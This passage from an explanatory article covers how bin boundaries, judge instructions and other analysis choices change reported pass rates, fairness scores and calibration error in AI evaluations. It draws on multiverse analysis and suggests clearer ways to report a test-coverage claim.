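Cuts at 0.6 and 0.7 give the lowest cell-averaged rate and a single cut at 0.1 gives the highest. Both divisions have full coverage. The weighted rate varies by only 2.5 points, so it is a much better headline figure for this assistant.

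These ranges show only how the choice of bins affects one fixed set of results. They are not confidence intervals because they leave out sampling error, which can be much larger or smaller than the effect of the bins. Testing another 600 wordings could easily move even the pooled rate by a point or two.

### Multiverse analysis

In a *multiverse analysis*, an analyst lists the decisions behind a result and the options for each, runs the analysis for every reasonable combination, and reports the whole distribution of results. Psychologists introduced the method in 2016, when many published findings in their field were failing to replicate.

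Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, applied it to the fairness of models that predict whether low-income Americans have public health insurance. Their fairness score compares racial groups on two rates: how often the model correctly identifies people who have coverage, and how often it wrongly says that people without coverage have it. The score is the largest gap between groups on either rate, so 0 means no gap and 1 is the worst possible. They scored each finished model in 28 ways by combining three decisions:

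- They either merged all the minority groups into one or kept every group separate.
- They either kept the smallest groups in the test data or left out certain groups.
- They used either all the test data or one of six subsets, such as only Los Angeles or only US citizens.

For 94.51% of the 61,440 models, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart, although the model had not changed. For 5.8%, the scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1. A developer could therefore present nearly any of these models as either very fair or very unfair.

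Merging groups can only lower this score or leave it the same, for the same reason that merging personas can't widen the spread between them. But the grouping alone did not cause the spread in scores, because the excluded groups and the subset of the population also varied. These choices also affect each other. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, so a single county may contain only a few of its members, and one or two wrong predictions could then push the score close to 1. Some of the spread in scores is probably due to this kind of sampling error.

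Simson and colleagues also varied nine decisions in the design of the models, including whether and how to bin age and income before training. Binning explained little of the variance in fairness. The three largest effects explained about 77% of it, and they involved how the researchers split the data for training and testing and where they set the cutoff for a positive prediction. Age binning wasn't among the ten largest effects, and income binning appeared there only in combination with other decisions, with each combination explaining at most 0.7%. However, these bins changed the information the models received, not how the researchers grouped the results, so the finding doesn't show that binning the results of an evaluation is harmless.

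A full multiverse analysis can take a lot of compute if every combination of choices requires training a new model, though Simson and colleagues found that a random 1% of the combinations was enough to identify the most important decisions. Scoring an existing model in different ways takes very little compute.

A multiverse can also show how unusual a published figure is. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) proposes the *m-value*, the probability that a plausible analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. When 42 research teams analysed the same data on immigration, 13.5% of their analyses were among the most extreme 5% of plausible ones. In the company's case, 24 of the 512 divisions give a cell-averaged pass rate of 93.5% or more, so the m-value would be 0.047 if all the divisions were equally plausible. Only six of the 24 also give full coverage. The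 divisions aren't all equally plausible, but a reader who saw these numbers would want to know why the company chose its three bins.

### Multiverse studies of language-model evaluation

In tests of language models, researchers have most often varied the wording of prompts and the instructions to the judge, the model that marks the answers. Vaccaro tested whether models show anchoring, a human tendency to adjust estimates towards a number seen earlier. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings, the results ranged from strong anchoring to the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models whose results agreed and presented them as evidence that the effect was general.

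Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had one judge model mark the same answers to 400 harmful requests under 12 sets of instructions, all of which defined harm in the same way. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's ranged only from 3.2% to 5.2%, so the spread for one system doesn't show how much another's rate will vary. The rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 percentage points, compared with 5.4 or less for every other category. Copyright requests made up a quarter of the tests, and the overall rates would have looked much steadier with fewer of them.

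Changing the judge's instructions, unlike moving a cut, requires running the judge again, and its verdicts can change by chance. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) separates the effect of the instructions from that of chance. A judge compared two models' answers to 500 prompts under eight sets of instructions, and Yorke repeated every setup unchanged. Repeating the default setup changed the outcome (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of prompts but moved the overall score by about one point, because changes in both directions mostly cancelled out. Switching from the default to instructions that put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes and moved the score by only half a point. That is 6.7 percentage points more changed outcomes than repeating each of those two setups produced on average.

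Many of these changes happened next to a cut. The judge marked each pair of answers once in each order, on a five-point scale. Yorke averaged the two marks and counted anything above zero as a win, anything below as a loss, and zero as a tie. When the original average was zero, a repeat changed the outcome 43.4% of the time, compared with about 5% for the clearest preferences. Moving the cuts so that averages of half a point also counted as ties reduced the overall rate of changed outcomes only from 21.2% to 19.3%.

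The most repeatable setup may not be the best. When Yorke told the judge to give only its verdict, without reasoning first, repeats changed 5.6% of outcomes, but the judge declared ties on 43.5% of prompts, up from 18.5%. Yorke recommends choosing a few alternative setups in advance, repeating each one, and reporting changes in both the overall score and the individual outcomes.

Some results change little when the analysis changes. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, ranks models by combining nine measures. Leaving out any one measure, or using medians instead of means, hardly changed the ranking, and the top three stayed the same. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) try to identify the better evaluation setups instead of reporting all of them. They prefer setups in which scores rise steadily during training, differ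 from chance, and rank models consistently. Using several prompts helped consistently, but the best way to pose a task depended on model size.

### Describing the results without bins

If the company has kept the exact distances, it can avoid bins altogether by fitting a curve, as METR does for time horizons. A logistic regression assumes that

probability of failure = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a + b × distance)))

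Treating each of the 600 tests as if it were in the middle of its tenth gives *a* ≈ −5.2 and *b* ≈ 7.1. The estimated failure rate reaches 10% at a distance of about 0.42 and 50% at about 0.73. These figures use all the tests and don't depend on any cut.

The curve also predicts a failure rate of 77% at 0.9, where the company has no tests. The usual 95% interval for this prediction, 56% to 90%, accounts for sampling error but not for the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape. A more flexible curve, based only on the assumption that failures never become rarer with distance, would show only that the failure rate at 0.9 is at least as high as at 0.8. Even that assumption could be wrong if, for example, very unusual wordings make the assistant ask the customer for clarification.

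A smoothed average assumes less about the overall shape of the relationship between distance and failure rate. To estimate the failure rate at a given distance, the tester averages the nearby results, giving the closest ones the most weight. The tester no longer has to choose where the bins start, but still has to choose how far "nearby" reaches, which has much the same effect as bin width. In geographers' terms, smoothing removes the zoning effect but not the scale effect.

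The same method can replace coverage. A density estimate spreads each test over a small stretch of the scale and adds up the results, which shows where tests are common or rare. The company can compare this with the density of real requests to find wordings that the tests underrepresent, such as those between 0.7 and 0.8, which make up 3% of real requests but only 1.7% of the tests. Density estimates become unreliable when there are many dimensions, because most of the space is far from any test.

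The company could also report the distance from each real request to the nearest test, and the largest of these distances, called the covering radius. This needs no bin boundaries or smoothing, but it depends entirely on how distance is measured, and it is informative about failures only if similar wordings get similar results. All these methods are easier to check than a single set of bins, but none can provide evidence where there are no tests.

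### The same problem in calibration error

Machine learning researchers have studied the effect of bins most closely for *expected calibration error* (ECE). A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it says it is 80% confident. To calculate ECE, researchers sort *N* answers into bins by confidence. If bin *b* contains n_b answers,

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

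Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 60% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives another 50 with 80% confidence and gets 60% right. With one bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 70%, so the ECE is 0. With two bins, one for each confidence level, the gap is 20 points in each, so the ECE is 0.20. Too few bins can therefore hide errors, as *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) found in some of its experiments.

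Too many bins can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated, because each bin holds few answers. If a perfectly calibrated model is always 70% confident, chance alone produces an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 11 points in a bin of ten answers, compared with about 1 point in a bin of 1,000. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) accordingly notes that ECE falls as the amount of data grows, even if the model's calibration stays the same.

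The position of the cuts matters especially for language models, because they tend to give round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, prompted six models for confidence scores from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common scores made up at least 78% of its answers. LLaMA-4-Maverick gave exactly 90 in 36% of cases. With ten equal bins, 90 lies on a cut, so changing which bin includes it moves more than a third of that model's answers.

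The usual remedies for calibration estimates resemble those for pass rates. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) reports that bins with equal numbers of answers give less biased estimates than bins of equal width. It also describes ECEsweep, which uses as many of these equal-count bins as possible while accuracy still rises with confidence. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses this method for language models. A fixed rule like this leaves testers less room to choose the number of bins that gives the result they want. This rule would suit paraphrase distance if failures increase with distance, but not a dimension such as message length, where very short and very long messages might both be hard.

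Changing the bins doesn't always change the conclusion. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), which compares ways of correcting the confidence of image models, recalculated ECE with 20 to 50 bins and found the same ranking of methods. A related measure changed more than ECE did because it weights all non-empty bins equally, even those with very little data. Nearly empty cells can distort cell-averaged pass rates in the same way.

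### Rewriting the company's claim

The company could replace "full coverage, 93.5% pass" with this:

> We tested the assistant once on each of 600 wordings of one request. We divided paraphrase distance, from 0 to 1, into ten equal bins. Our tests reached only the eight bins up to 0.8, and five of those had at least 30 tests. Weighted by how often our customers use wordings at each distance, the pass rate was 92.3% (95% interval: about 90% to 95%). In the worst bin, from 0.7 to 0.8, 6 of 10 tests failed (interval: 31% to 83%). With cuts at other tenths of the scale, the weighted pass rate is between 92.2% and 94.7%, and the unweighted average of the bins is between 65.5% and 95.8%.

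The main pass rate is only about one point lower than before. The larger change is that a customer can now see that unusual wordings often fail and that the company never tested the most unusual ones. If the company chose the ten bins after seeing the results, it should say so. It should also name its distance measure and say what counted as a pass.

### Questions to ask about someone else's claim

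- What are the dimensions, the range and the cuts, and did the testers choose them before seeing the results?
- Which inputs did the testers leave out, and will the system receive any of them in real use?
- How many tests does a cell need to count as covered, and how many covered cells only just meet that minimum?
- Does the coverage figure refer to whole cells or only to pairs of values?
- Is the pass rate pooled, cell-averaged or weighted, and where do the weights come from?
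- What did the system have to do to pass, who or what judged it, and how many verdicts change when the judge runs again?
- How many tests and failures are there in the worst cell?
- How much do the figures change with finer, coarser and shifted cuts, and how many alternatives did the testers try?
- Will the testers share the exact inputs and results, so that someone else can recalculate the figures with different bins?
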